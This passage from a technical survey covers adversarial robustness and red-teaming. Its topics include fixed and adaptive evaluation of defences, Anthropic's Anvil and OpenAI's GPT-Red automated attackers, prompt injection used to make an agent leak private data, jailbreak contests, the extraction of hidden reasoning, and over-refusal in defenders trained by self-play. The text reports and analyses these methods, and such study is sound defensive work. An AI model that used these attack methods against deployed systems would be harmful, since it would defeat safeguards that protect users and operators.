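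Suppose there are 900 weak features with a mean of 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1. Each one alone points to the right class only about 54 per cent of the time. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 1/30, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak features. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can shift that mean from 0.1 to −0.1, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The same attack only reduces the strong feature from 1 to 0.8, which still points to the right class. A classifier that uses the strong feature alone is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack.

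No cleverer classifier can avoid the choice. Suppose one is right on 99 per cent of ordinary inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, and the classifier errs on at most 1 per cent of all inputs, so it can err on at most a fifth of that group. On the others it must follow the weak features against the strong one. Now take an input whose strong feature is right and let the attacker reverse the weak ones. It looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time and gets the class wrong. Its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 per cent. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, then

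accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × ordinary error rate

More data would not help, because the limit comes from the features themselves.

Tsipras and colleagues also got some robustness without an adversary by training a simple linear classifier on MNIST in the ordinary way, using only the features that were fairly well correlated with the label. In this case, the adversary would have been useful for identifying which features to ignore. Nobody can list the reliable features of photographs in advance, so the adversary is much harder to replace there.

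People recognise photographs accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes, so an obvious objection is that a classifier should be able to do the same. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may need those features to reach their present accuracy. This seems a reasonable defence of the model as an explanation of current networks, but it doesn't settle whether better ones could avoid the trade-off.

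### Robust and ordinary accuracy in 2026

The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. Its leading CIFAR-10 model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, correctly classifies 93.68 per cent of ordinary images and 73.71 per cent of attacked images at ε = 8. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed this 2024 model in first place in June 2026. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same model, scored 75.28 per cent against AutoAttack but only 73.10 per cent against an attack that took the operation into account. Better models may exist outside the leaderboard.

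Mądry and colleagues' original model scores 44 per cent on AutoAttack, an error of 56 points. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits error under attack into ordinary error and boundary error, which is the share of images that a model classifies correctly until someone alters them. The original model had about 13 points of ordinary error and 43 of boundary error. Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model has roughly half as much of each, with 6.3 and 20.0 points, for a total of 26.3. They trained it with TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues derived from this split and that lets an engineer choose how much weight to give each part.

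Much of the improvement required larger networks and more data. The 2024 model was trained on 500 million images, most of them generated by a diffusion model, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra compute improves worst-case training less than it improves ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

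Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 altered images that their model got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5 per cent. In 727 of the images, the alteration apparently removed the labelled object or turned it into something else, and without those images the model's score rises to 79.5 per cent. The three people were all members of the research team, so this is only a rough estimate. The team's preliminary results suggest that attacks during training can also create images that no longer match their labels, in which case the model sometimes learns wrong labels.

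*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models to measure the loss in ordinary accuracy. The table gives figures for the most robust model on each benchmark and the best ordinary model of any design, along with the average accuracy lost relative to an ordinary network of the same design.

| Benchmark | ε | Most robust model, ordinary accuracy | Most robust model, under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model | Average loss, same design |
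|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The most robust models here are all versions of MeanSparse, so their scores under attack may be too high. The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that model often has a better design. The last column is fairer, but it covers only ten models for CIFAR-100, and its ordinary accuracies come from published papers rather than new training runs. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models also used extra training data, which would hide some of the loss. Even so, an engineer who expects no attacks would usually lose several points of accuracy by using a robust model, without any benefit.

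### When worst-case inputs raise ordinary accuracy

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) used altered images to improve accuracy on unaltered ones. Xie, Tan and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the two kinds of image have different statistics. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale values by their mean and spread across a batch. Statistics calculated from a mixed batch may suit neither kind of image. The paper's method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds, with separate normalisation layers for each, and shares the rest of the network. At test time it uses only the normalisation layers for unaltered images.

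AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then the leading network, from 84.5 to 85.2 per cent. The gain was larger on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually hard but unaltered photographs, where accuracy rose from 37.7 to 44.7 per cent.

The separate layers mattered most for ResNet, an older type of network. Without them, training on a mix of altered and ordinary images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp, which uses them, raised it by 0.4. Xie and colleagues also kept the alterations small, with an ε of at most 4, whereas earlier studies had used 16. Networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 gained at most 0.4 points, while larger ones gained at least 0.6. The smallest network did best with an ε of 1. When the alterations were small, mixed training improved a large EfficientNet even without the separate layers, raising B7's accuracy by 0.6 points.

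Altering images without an adversary can also help. AutoAugment, which applies operations such as rotation and shearing, improved the smallest EfficientNet by 0.5 points over basic image processing, compared with 0.3 for AdvProp. On B7, AutoAugment added 0.5 points, AdvProp added 0.9, and using both added 1.2. AdvProp therefore beat AutoAugment only in larger networks. It also used much more compute, since a five-step search followed by training on both versions of each image takes about seven passes through the network instead of one. The comparison doesn't show what ordinary training would have achieved with the same compute. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) aimed to reduce the compute needed, and reported that the original method improved ResNet-50 by 0.8 points in its own run, twice the gain that Xie and colleagues reported.

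Training on worst-case inputs can also help when data is scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on unaltered MNIST images when the network had few training examples, but reduced it as the number of examples grew. With little data, a network trained only on ordinary images may not learn that a digit stays the same when its pixels change slightly. Training on altered images teaches it this.

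Something similar may explain the results for language encoders, models that turn text into numbers for tasks such as classification. Engineers often fine-tune them on small datasets. Words can't change by small amounts, so the search alters their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model. In 2019 Chen Zhu and colleagues used one such method, FreeLB, only during fine-tuning. It raised BERT-base's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and the stronger RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. In 2020 Xiaodong Liu and colleagues applied the idea to pre-training as well. RoBERTa improved when they continued its pre-training with altered embeddings, but not when they continued without them.

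The altered embeddings usually don't match any real word, so an attacker couldn't type them. Training on them probably helps by making the model give similar answers to similar inputs. These encoders are much smaller than today's leading language models, and the gain was already small for the stronger of the two in FreeLB's tests.

### Questions that people write to fool a model

People can also search for inputs that make a model fail. In adversarial data collection, they try to write examples that the model answers wrongly, and they see its answers in real time. The examples are ordinary text with correct labels, so they avoid the problem of unnatural inputs. They may still be poor training data if they concentrate on one model's faults.

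In 2021, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues ran a study of question answering in which they randomly assigned paid workers to write questions about passages, either with or without a model to fool. Random assignment matters because people who choose to write adversarial questions might be better writers anyway. The researchers then trained several models on the resulting datasets. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of question-answering datasets from other sources, so testing only on adversarial questions would have hidden the loss.

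Eric Wallace and colleagues argued in 2022 that such studies had stopped too early. They trained models to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph, using 20 rounds of examples written for a small set of paragraphs. Some writers had no model to fool, while others tried to fool a model that improved from round to round. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26 per cent fewer errors on a test set compiled by experts than models trained on the ordinary examples.

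The number of rounds probably explains part of the difference. A writer who finds that a fixed model misreads dates can keep asking about dates, but once a model learns to read them, the writer has to find something else. Over 20 rounds, the examples come to cover many kinds of difficulty. Wallace and colleagues found that their adversarial examples had more varied words and sentence structures than the ordinary ones, and fewer accidental clues to the right answer.

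The two studies also measured different things. Kaushik and colleagues tested whether the training helped on unfamiliar datasets, while Wallace and colleagues studied one task in depth using few paragraphs. Both results could be true. Many rounds of writing examples to fool a model may teach it a narrow task thoroughly, while a short effort makes it worse at questions that nobody wrote to fool it. Testing on unfamiliar text after 20 rounds would help check this explanation. Neither study compared adversarial examples with equally hard ones from writers who had no model to fool. The adversarial examples in the longer study were harder, which might explain much of their advantage.

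### Disturbances in control tasks

A controller that learns in a simulator may fail on a real machine whose weight or friction is slightly different. In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a second network pushes the simulated machine and receives the negative of the controller's reward. The two networks train in turns. On simulated walking, hopping and swimming bodies, controllers trained this way coped better with changes in mass and friction than controllers trained normally, and they did better even with no disturbance. The pushes need a limit, because a strong enough push would make any controller fail.

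*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training wind farm controllers against an adversary. A turbine leaves slower air behind it, so the next one produces less power. Turning the front turbine slightly sideways loses some of its own power but steers the slow air away. The study trained controllers to do this on a simulated farm with two turbines. The adversary falsified the readings for wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power within set limits, and its reward was the negative of the controller's.

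The study tested three ways of training a controller against an adversary. In the first, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary, and each new adversary only against the latest controller. In the second, controllers faced a pool of all past adversaries as well as random errors. In the third, controller and adversary trained at the same time. Another controller trained only on random errors within the same limits, to test whether choosing the errors maliciously made a difference.

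In its worst case, the best controller from the first arrangement produced 7.9 per cent more power than an unsteered farm. In their worst cases, the controller trained on random errors lost 39 per cent and the other lost 32 per cent. In one attack, the adversary made the rear turbine's power appear to be zero and falsified other readings. The controller trained on random errors then ordered angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine, while the best controller still gained almost 16 per cent.

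Training against only the latest opponent gave the best result, which is surprising because in rock-paper-scissors this kind of training just cycles through the same strategies. There were signs of cycling here too, as some controllers in the sequence forgot how to work with accurate readings and later ones relearned it. Controllers trained against the pool did better than the rest in nearly every round when readings were accurate or had only random errors, although they too forgot after the eighth round. Simultaneous training settled into a state where the adversary dominated.

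The ranking of the three arrangements is weak evidence. Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results. They also chose the best controllers by their average results against trained adversaries, then reused some of those adversaries in the final comparison. The winning controller came from the seventh round, so some of its advantage over the one trained on random errors may come from additional training. The simulation left out turbulence and covered only a narrow range of wind speeds and directions.

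The same study tested a conventional controller that calculated steering angles with a model of the farm. Its design ensured that false readings could at worst remove the benefit of steering. It did very well with accurate readings, and against several adversaries it produced about as much power as an unsteered farm. An engineer who can build in such a limit avoids the worst losses without adversarial training, though the best adversarially trained controller still produced more power under attack.

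## When does red-teaming find more than ordinary testing?

Ordinary testing tries a system on typical inputs and counts the errors, while red-teamers choose inputs they expect to cause failures. Red-teaming finds more when failures are rare and red-teamers can use the result of each attempt to decide where to look next. It matters most when attackers will also be looking for failures.

### Rare failures

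Suppose a system fails on one input in a million, and a tester draws n inputs at random. Then

chance of seeing the failure at least once = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

This reaches 95 per cent when n is about three million. With 1,000 tests, the chance is only about one in a thousand.

A search that learns from each attempt can be far quicker than random guessing. Suppose a program crashes only if a file begins with four particular bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, which makes about 4.3 billion combinations, so random guessing would usually take billions of attempts. But if the program checks one byte at a time and the tester can see how many bytes matched, finding each byte takes at most 256 attempts, and the whole search takes at most 1,024. If the program compares all four bytes at once, the tester learns almost nothing from a wrong guess, so the advantage disappears and reading the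 code would work better than guessing.

An attacker needs only one failure, so an average failure rate is the wrong measure when someone is looking for failures. In 2025 Andy Zou and colleagues reported on a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules. About 60,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.3 per cent. At this rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attackers can do better by reusing and sharing attacks that work.

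### Fuzzing, penetration testing and bug bounties

Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. When Barton Miller and colleagues tried this with random characters in 1990, they crashed between a quarter and a third of the Unix utilities they tested. These failures were so common that random search was enough to find them.

Coverage-guided fuzzing adds feedback. The fuzzer makes small random changes to a few starting files and records which parts of the program's code each altered file reaches. It keeps any file that reaches new code and changes it further. In the four-byte case, each correct byte leads to new code, so the fuzzer can find the bytes one at a time.

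Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed passwords and keys, went unnoticed for two years before researchers disclosed it in 2014. A year later the journalist Hanno Böck ran a coverage-guided fuzzer on the old code, and it found the flaw within hours. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has run similar fuzzers on open-source projects since 2016. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities, many of them in projects with their own test suites.

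Penetration testers try to break into a working system within agreed limits. Unlike a basic fuzzer, they can recognise a failure that doesn't cause a crash, such as one patient being able to open another's records. In 2011 Andrew Austin and Laurie Williams compared several methods on electronic health-record systems. Systematic manual penetration testing found the most design flaws, while automated analysis of the source code found the most coding errors. The methods found largely different vulnerabilities, so using only the most productive one would have missed many.

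Bug bounties pay outsiders for the flaws they report. Matthew Finifter and colleagues studied the Chrome and Firefox programmes in 2013. Over three years, bounty hunters found about a quarter of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed in each browser, and each programme cost roughly as much as one full-time engineer. This is good evidence that outsiders find flaws that a company's own staff and tests miss.

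A bounty's terms also affect what people look for. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers a prize for universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably make a model break its rules whatever the question. Someone who wants the prize has little reason to look for other failures. Bounties can also attract false reports. The developers of curl, a widely used download tool, ended theirs in January 2026 after receiving many worthless reports written with AI.

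### AI systems that search for software flaws

Language models can read code, which should help when a fuzzer gets no useful feedback. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested this on 21 known logic bugs, which make a program break a rule it should follow but don't necessarily crash it. Nine of the bugs came from SQLite, a database program whose developers report having about 590 times as much test code as program code.

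The researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix. They counted a bug as found if the model produced an input on which the fixed and unfixed versions behaved differently. In a second set of trials, they also told the model which rule the program was supposed to follow.

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
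| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

In code review, the model reads the code, guesses what might go wrong and tests the guess. In an informal proof, it tries to show that the code always follows the rule. Symbolic execution uses a separate engine to work out which inputs reach each part of the code. In the second set of symbolic execution trials, the model itself spotted 13 bugs, but the engine confirmed only two.

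Giving the two best methods the rule for what counted as a failure nearly doubled one score and more than doubled the other, so much of the difficulty was evidently in knowing what counted as a failure. The comparison puts fuzzing at a disadvantage. SQLite's developers had already fuzzed it for years, so the remaining bugs were probably the kind that fuzzers tend to miss. The test also left out crashes, which fuzzing is best at finding.

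Some models may have remembered the bugs from their training data. When asked about the bugs without seeing the code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Nine of the bugs weren't recognised by any model. In code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none of those nine, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, so memory can't explain all of the improvement. The trials also found 316 bugs outside the test set, 127 of them apparently new to the projects' maintainers.

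Anthropic also gives selected organisations access to its most capable models through its Glasswing programme. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, these partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. This figure, from a survey of some of the partners, shows that the models find many flaws, but it doesn't show how many a fuzzer or a human team would have found for the same money.

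AI systems can also combine flaws that would do little harm separately, and testing one component at a time would miss these combinations. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* describes Anthropic's claim that an unreleased model combined four flaws to get through several layers of Chrome's protection. Outsiders can't repeat the test because they don't have access to the model.

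In another case, AI agents from the startup Cathedral broke into some of Anthropic's business systems through flaws in third-party products, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral's human researchers had failed for several days before its agents succeeded in less than 12 hours. The agents may have benefited from what the people had learned, so this isn't a clean comparison. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

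### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a defence

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to phrase a harmful request, and a developer builds a filter that blocks exactly 50 of them. If the developer tests the filter on those 50, the attack success rate is zero, but an attacker who picks a phrasing at random gets through 95 per cent of the time. Real filters also block some phrasings their developers never collected, but testing only on the phrasings they did collect can't show how many.

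Holding some attacks back for the test helps, but a real attacker also sees what the filter blocks and tries something else. An adaptive evaluation lets the attacker respond to the particular defence in this way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that most of the 12 published defences they tested failed against adaptive attackers, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Similarly, in 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading conference. Seven mainly made the attacker's search harder to carry out, and the researchers completely defeated six of those.

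Anthropic's automated red-teaming system, Anvil, allows a comparison of fixed and adaptive tests during the development of a real defence. Anvil runs many copies of Claude at once, and each adjusts its requests to the target model according to the replies. Anthropic used it while improving the filters that stop its models from revealing their hidden reasoning, the working a model does before it answers. The figures below are from 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press account of Anthropic's technical post.

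| Measure | Earlier filters | Later filters |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks that the filters missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction in live traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate of extraction in live traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

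On recorded attacks, the later filters look almost perfect, with a miss rate nearly 80 times lower. Anvil still got through them, but needed three to three and a half times as many requests. The live results varied, and attack success against Opus 5 fell by only a little more than half. The rows use different measures and partly different models, and Anthropic made other improvements over the same period. Still, someone who had seen only the first row would have greatly overestimated the protection. Recorded attacks remain useful for quickly checking that an old weakness hasn't come back.

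Testing with single questions can mislead in a similar way. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argues that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

### Human and automated red teams

Public competitions are one way to find skilled human testers. In September 2024, the security company Gray Swan launched Arena, a contest with prizes for making AI models break their rules. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that clever participants could usually defeat even the best-protected models within about a day. The most successful participant was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a company recruiting only security specialists would have missed.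 Models have since become more robust, and the contests now involve agents that browse and act. Attacking these agents takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The contest that began in October 2026 offered $300,000 in prizes.

Automated attackers are an obvious response to this shortage, and OpenAI has compared one, GPT-Red, with human testers. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap compares another with participants in bug bounties that ran from April to September 2026 and targeted the company's biological-weapons filters. Both sides attacked three generations of filters with the same eight questions, giving 24 question-filter pairs. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

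People still tried a wider range of approaches. Anthropic's researchers had Claude sort samples of both sides' attacks into 54 strategies, according to 凤凰网. People used 48 of them and Anvil used 36, with 30 in common. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the shared strategies. The strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, against 0.38 for those that only people used. Anvil was therefore the more effective attacker, but a company that relied on it alone would have missed a third of the strategies. Weaker strategies could become important once a repair blocks the strong ones. Researchers can also give Anvil strategies to start from, so some of its success may depend on earlier human discoveries.

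The gap between Anvil and human experts was largest in the number of requests. In the tests on hidden reasoning, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while the experts needed about 102,200. But a first success depends partly on luck, and the worst leaks each side found were about equally serious. Requests also cost much less when a program makes them than when a person does, so comparing money or working hours could give a different ratio.

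Comparisons also depend on what counts as a success. In one cybersecurity test, outside experts reported breaking the safeguards in 11 of the 22 cases they tried. Anthropic rejected nine of those 11 because the experts had used less protected models for part of the work. Under this stricter rule, Anvil succeeded in all 24 cases, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first success. The rule makes sense for judging one model's safeguards, but a real attacker can use as many models as they like.

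Some of Anvil's advantage probably comes from better feedback. It has tools for probing the filters' scores, which Anthropic's previous automated system lacked. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks and the older system completed 75. Access also helps human testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers could look for more sophisticated weaknesses when they had early versions of the safeguards and models with different levels of protection. A fair comparison of human and automated testers would give both the same access.

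Automated tests are easier to repeat because a program can start each test from the same point, while a person remembers the weaknesses they found in earlier versions. Anthropic built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Testing with this library cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours and still produced the same ranking of the filters. Outside groups may find the full test harder to repeat, because when Anthropic left Claude's normal safeguards on for the attacking model, they blocked up to 97 per cent of Anvil's sessions.

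### What red-team results can't show

A bank that wants to know how often its chatbot misstates a fee to ordinary users should check a random sample of conversations. If 200 of 10,000 sampled conversations contain the error, the error rate is about 2 per cent, give or take 0.3 points. A red team's success rate doesn't give this estimate, even when its failed attempts are counted, because the testers don't choose their inputs at random. Once a red team has found a new kind of failure, though, developers can search ordinary conversations to see how common it is.

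A red team that finds no failures also proves little. Three million random tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a million, but that calculation doesn't work for a red team, because its attempts aren't a random sample. In February 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that a prototype filter had withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak. A public challenge followed, with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one team passed every level with a universal jailbreak. The challenge may have used a later version of the filter that refused fewer harmless requests, so the first result wasn't necessarily wrong, but it was a poor guide to what the next group would find.

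Results also depend heavily on effort. In 2020 Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk ran fuzzers on hundreds of programs and found that each additional vulnerability in a given time required exponentially more machines. A search may therefore stop finding vulnerabilities because its budget is too small, even though more remain.

Testers can report the hours, requests and access they had, and test two defences with the same budget. For example, measuring the number of requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeed lets a developer say that a new filter takes about three times as much work to defeat, which is more useful than a list of successful attacks. On the cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic's safeguards raised the cost of an attack by up to 28 times.

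This reply works well for comparing defences against the same attacker, but it doesn't show how a defence will do against someone with a new idea or a stronger model. Anvil generally succeeds more often when it runs on a more capable version of Claude, so a defence that takes 9,000 requests to defeat today may take far fewer next year.

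## Should a defender train against a live attacker or a fixed set of attacks?

Once red-teaming has shown how a model fails, developers can train that model, which researchers call the defender, to resist the attacks that worked. The simplest source of training data is a fixed set of attacks, but the defender may learn to resist those and remain vulnerable to new ones. The alternative is a live attacker, a second model that keeps learning to defeat the defender. A frozen attacker is a middle option that writes new attacks but never learns from the results.

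In three studies that made some version of this comparison, defenders trained against a live attacker were more robust. But with a live attacker, the defender may learn to refuse everything, and the attacker may settle on a single trick.

### How GPT-Red trains

The largest published example is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI described in July 2026. It specialises in prompt injections, which are messages meant to override the instructions a model should follow. They often appear in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page.

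*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that starts with a choice of task, defender and goal for the attacker. For example, the task might be to arrange a meeting using the messages in an inbox, and the attacker's goal might be to make the defender send private data to a stranger. The attacker may edit one part of what the defender will read, and it must be a part that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the text of one email.

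The attacker drafts its edit and tests it on the defender through a query tool, which shows what the defender did. The attacker can then revise the edit and test it again. When the attacker submits a final version, the system discards the trial runs and checks that the edit obeys the rules. An invalid edit earns no reward. The system inserts a valid edit and resumes the defender's work from that point. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models, and the loop repeats with a new task.

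The game is not zero-sum, because the defender also has to finish its task. A defender that stops work whenever it reads something suspicious will defeat the attacker but earn no reward. In some of GPT-Red's other tasks, the attacker's and defender's rewards are exact opposites.

### Frozen and trained attackers compared

Wallace and colleagues compared three kinds of attacker in a smaller experiment. In each task, the defender had a high-priority instruction, and the attacker wrote a lower-priority message to make the defender break it. The first attacker was a frozen language model working from a written prompt. The second was also frozen but could query the defender and revise its attack. The third trained alongside the defender in self-play. On held-out tests, the defender that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

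This is direct evidence for training against a live attacker, but two details weaken it. Five of the six sets of held-out attacks came wholly or partly from trained attackers, so the tests probably favoured a defender that had practised against one. Training the attacker also takes compute that a frozen attacker doesn't need.

In the self-play run, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, old or new. Training therefore didn't keep cycling through the same strategies, which is what naive training does in rock-paper-scissors. Simple attacks appeared first, and more complex ones appeared after the defender had learned to resist the simple ones.

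An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender but did worse against others. It was also more prone to mode collapse. Preliminary runs with a single learning defender often led to the same collapse, so letting the defender learn wasn't enough to prevent it.

Adding defenders with different strengths helped, since an attack that beats one may fail against another. In one run, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and attacks that beat one didn't always work on the other eight. The variety in that run came from having many opponents, since none of them were learning.

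### GPT-Red's results

OpenAI trained the full version of GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using roughly as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its main models. Wallace and colleagues compared it with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it couldn't query the defender, and better when it could. GPT-Red succeeded much more often than either. The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

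OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts succeeded. The human attacks from the competition all failed when the researchers replayed them, but people had not written them to target GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent of one category of difficult attacks, compared with 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole improvement.

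GPT-5.6 did less well on some of the harder held-out tests, which included unusually strong attacks and types of task missing from its robustness training. It resisted between just over half and 89 per cent of these attacks, though errors in the tests may have lowered the scores. Wallace and colleagues say they also measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, but they give no rate. All of these results come from OpenAI's testing of its own models, and many are from internal tests.

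GPT-Red trained against defenders only up to GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.6 seems to have trained on attacks from an attacker that had already finished learning. If so, GPT-5.6's results don't show that a live attacker is necessary at every stage. A fixed set of attacks may work well if it is large, varied, and written by a strong attacker.

### One model on both sides

Self-RedTeam, a method first released in 2025, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), each round starts with a harmful or harmless request. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten version and replies. Both sides reason privately before acting.

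A classifier then decides whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmlessness of its reply and another for refusing or answering correctly. If both amounts are 1, the rewards are:

| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
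| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Half the original requests are harmless, and the attacker earns an extra reward for preserving the original intent. A defender that refuses everything therefore earns an average reward of 1, while one that always distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones averages 2.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on fixed attacks, using the same reinforcement-learning method for both. In some versions, they also trained the model to imitate the original model's answers, to preserve its conversational ability. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model. WildJailbreak, HarmBench and DAN are public collections of attacks. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's.

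| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | HarmBench attacks that succeed | DAN attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and imitation | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
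| Self-play and imitation | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the defender safer on most tests, but the defender also refused a few more harmless requests. With imitation, the two methods took almost the same time to train on a similar model, so extra compute probably doesn't explain the difference. The improvement also held when judges not used in training scored the results. It was smaller against an attacker that planned over several turns of conversation, where the attack success rate fell only from 76 to 66 per cent.

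But the two defenders didn't face equally difficult attacks. The defender trained on fixed attacks soon resisted nearly all of them and had little left to learn, while the self-play defender kept meeting attacks that could still beat it. The result therefore supports using attacks that get harder as the defender improves, but it doesn't show that they have to come from a live attacker.

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker alone against a frozen defender. One tactic made up 86.3 per cent of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30 per cent in self-play. This agrees with what Wallace and colleagues found when they trained only the attacker.

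### A guarantee that allows refusing everything

Liu and colleagues support self-play with a theorem about a simplified version of the game. A reward model gives each reply a score between −1 and 1, where a negative score means the reply is unsafe. The defender tries to maximise the score and the attacker tries to minimise it. If refusing always scores zero, the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium.

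The defender could refuse every prompt and score zero, so its equilibrium score must be at least zero. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could lower the defender's score by always sending that prompt, but at equilibrium neither player can gain by deviating. The defender must therefore score zero or more on every prompt.

The guarantee depends on the reward model scoring safety correctly and on training reaching an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching one exactly is difficult in practice. If the defender chooses its replies at random, the guarantee covers only the average score for each prompt, so an occasional reply could still be unsafe.

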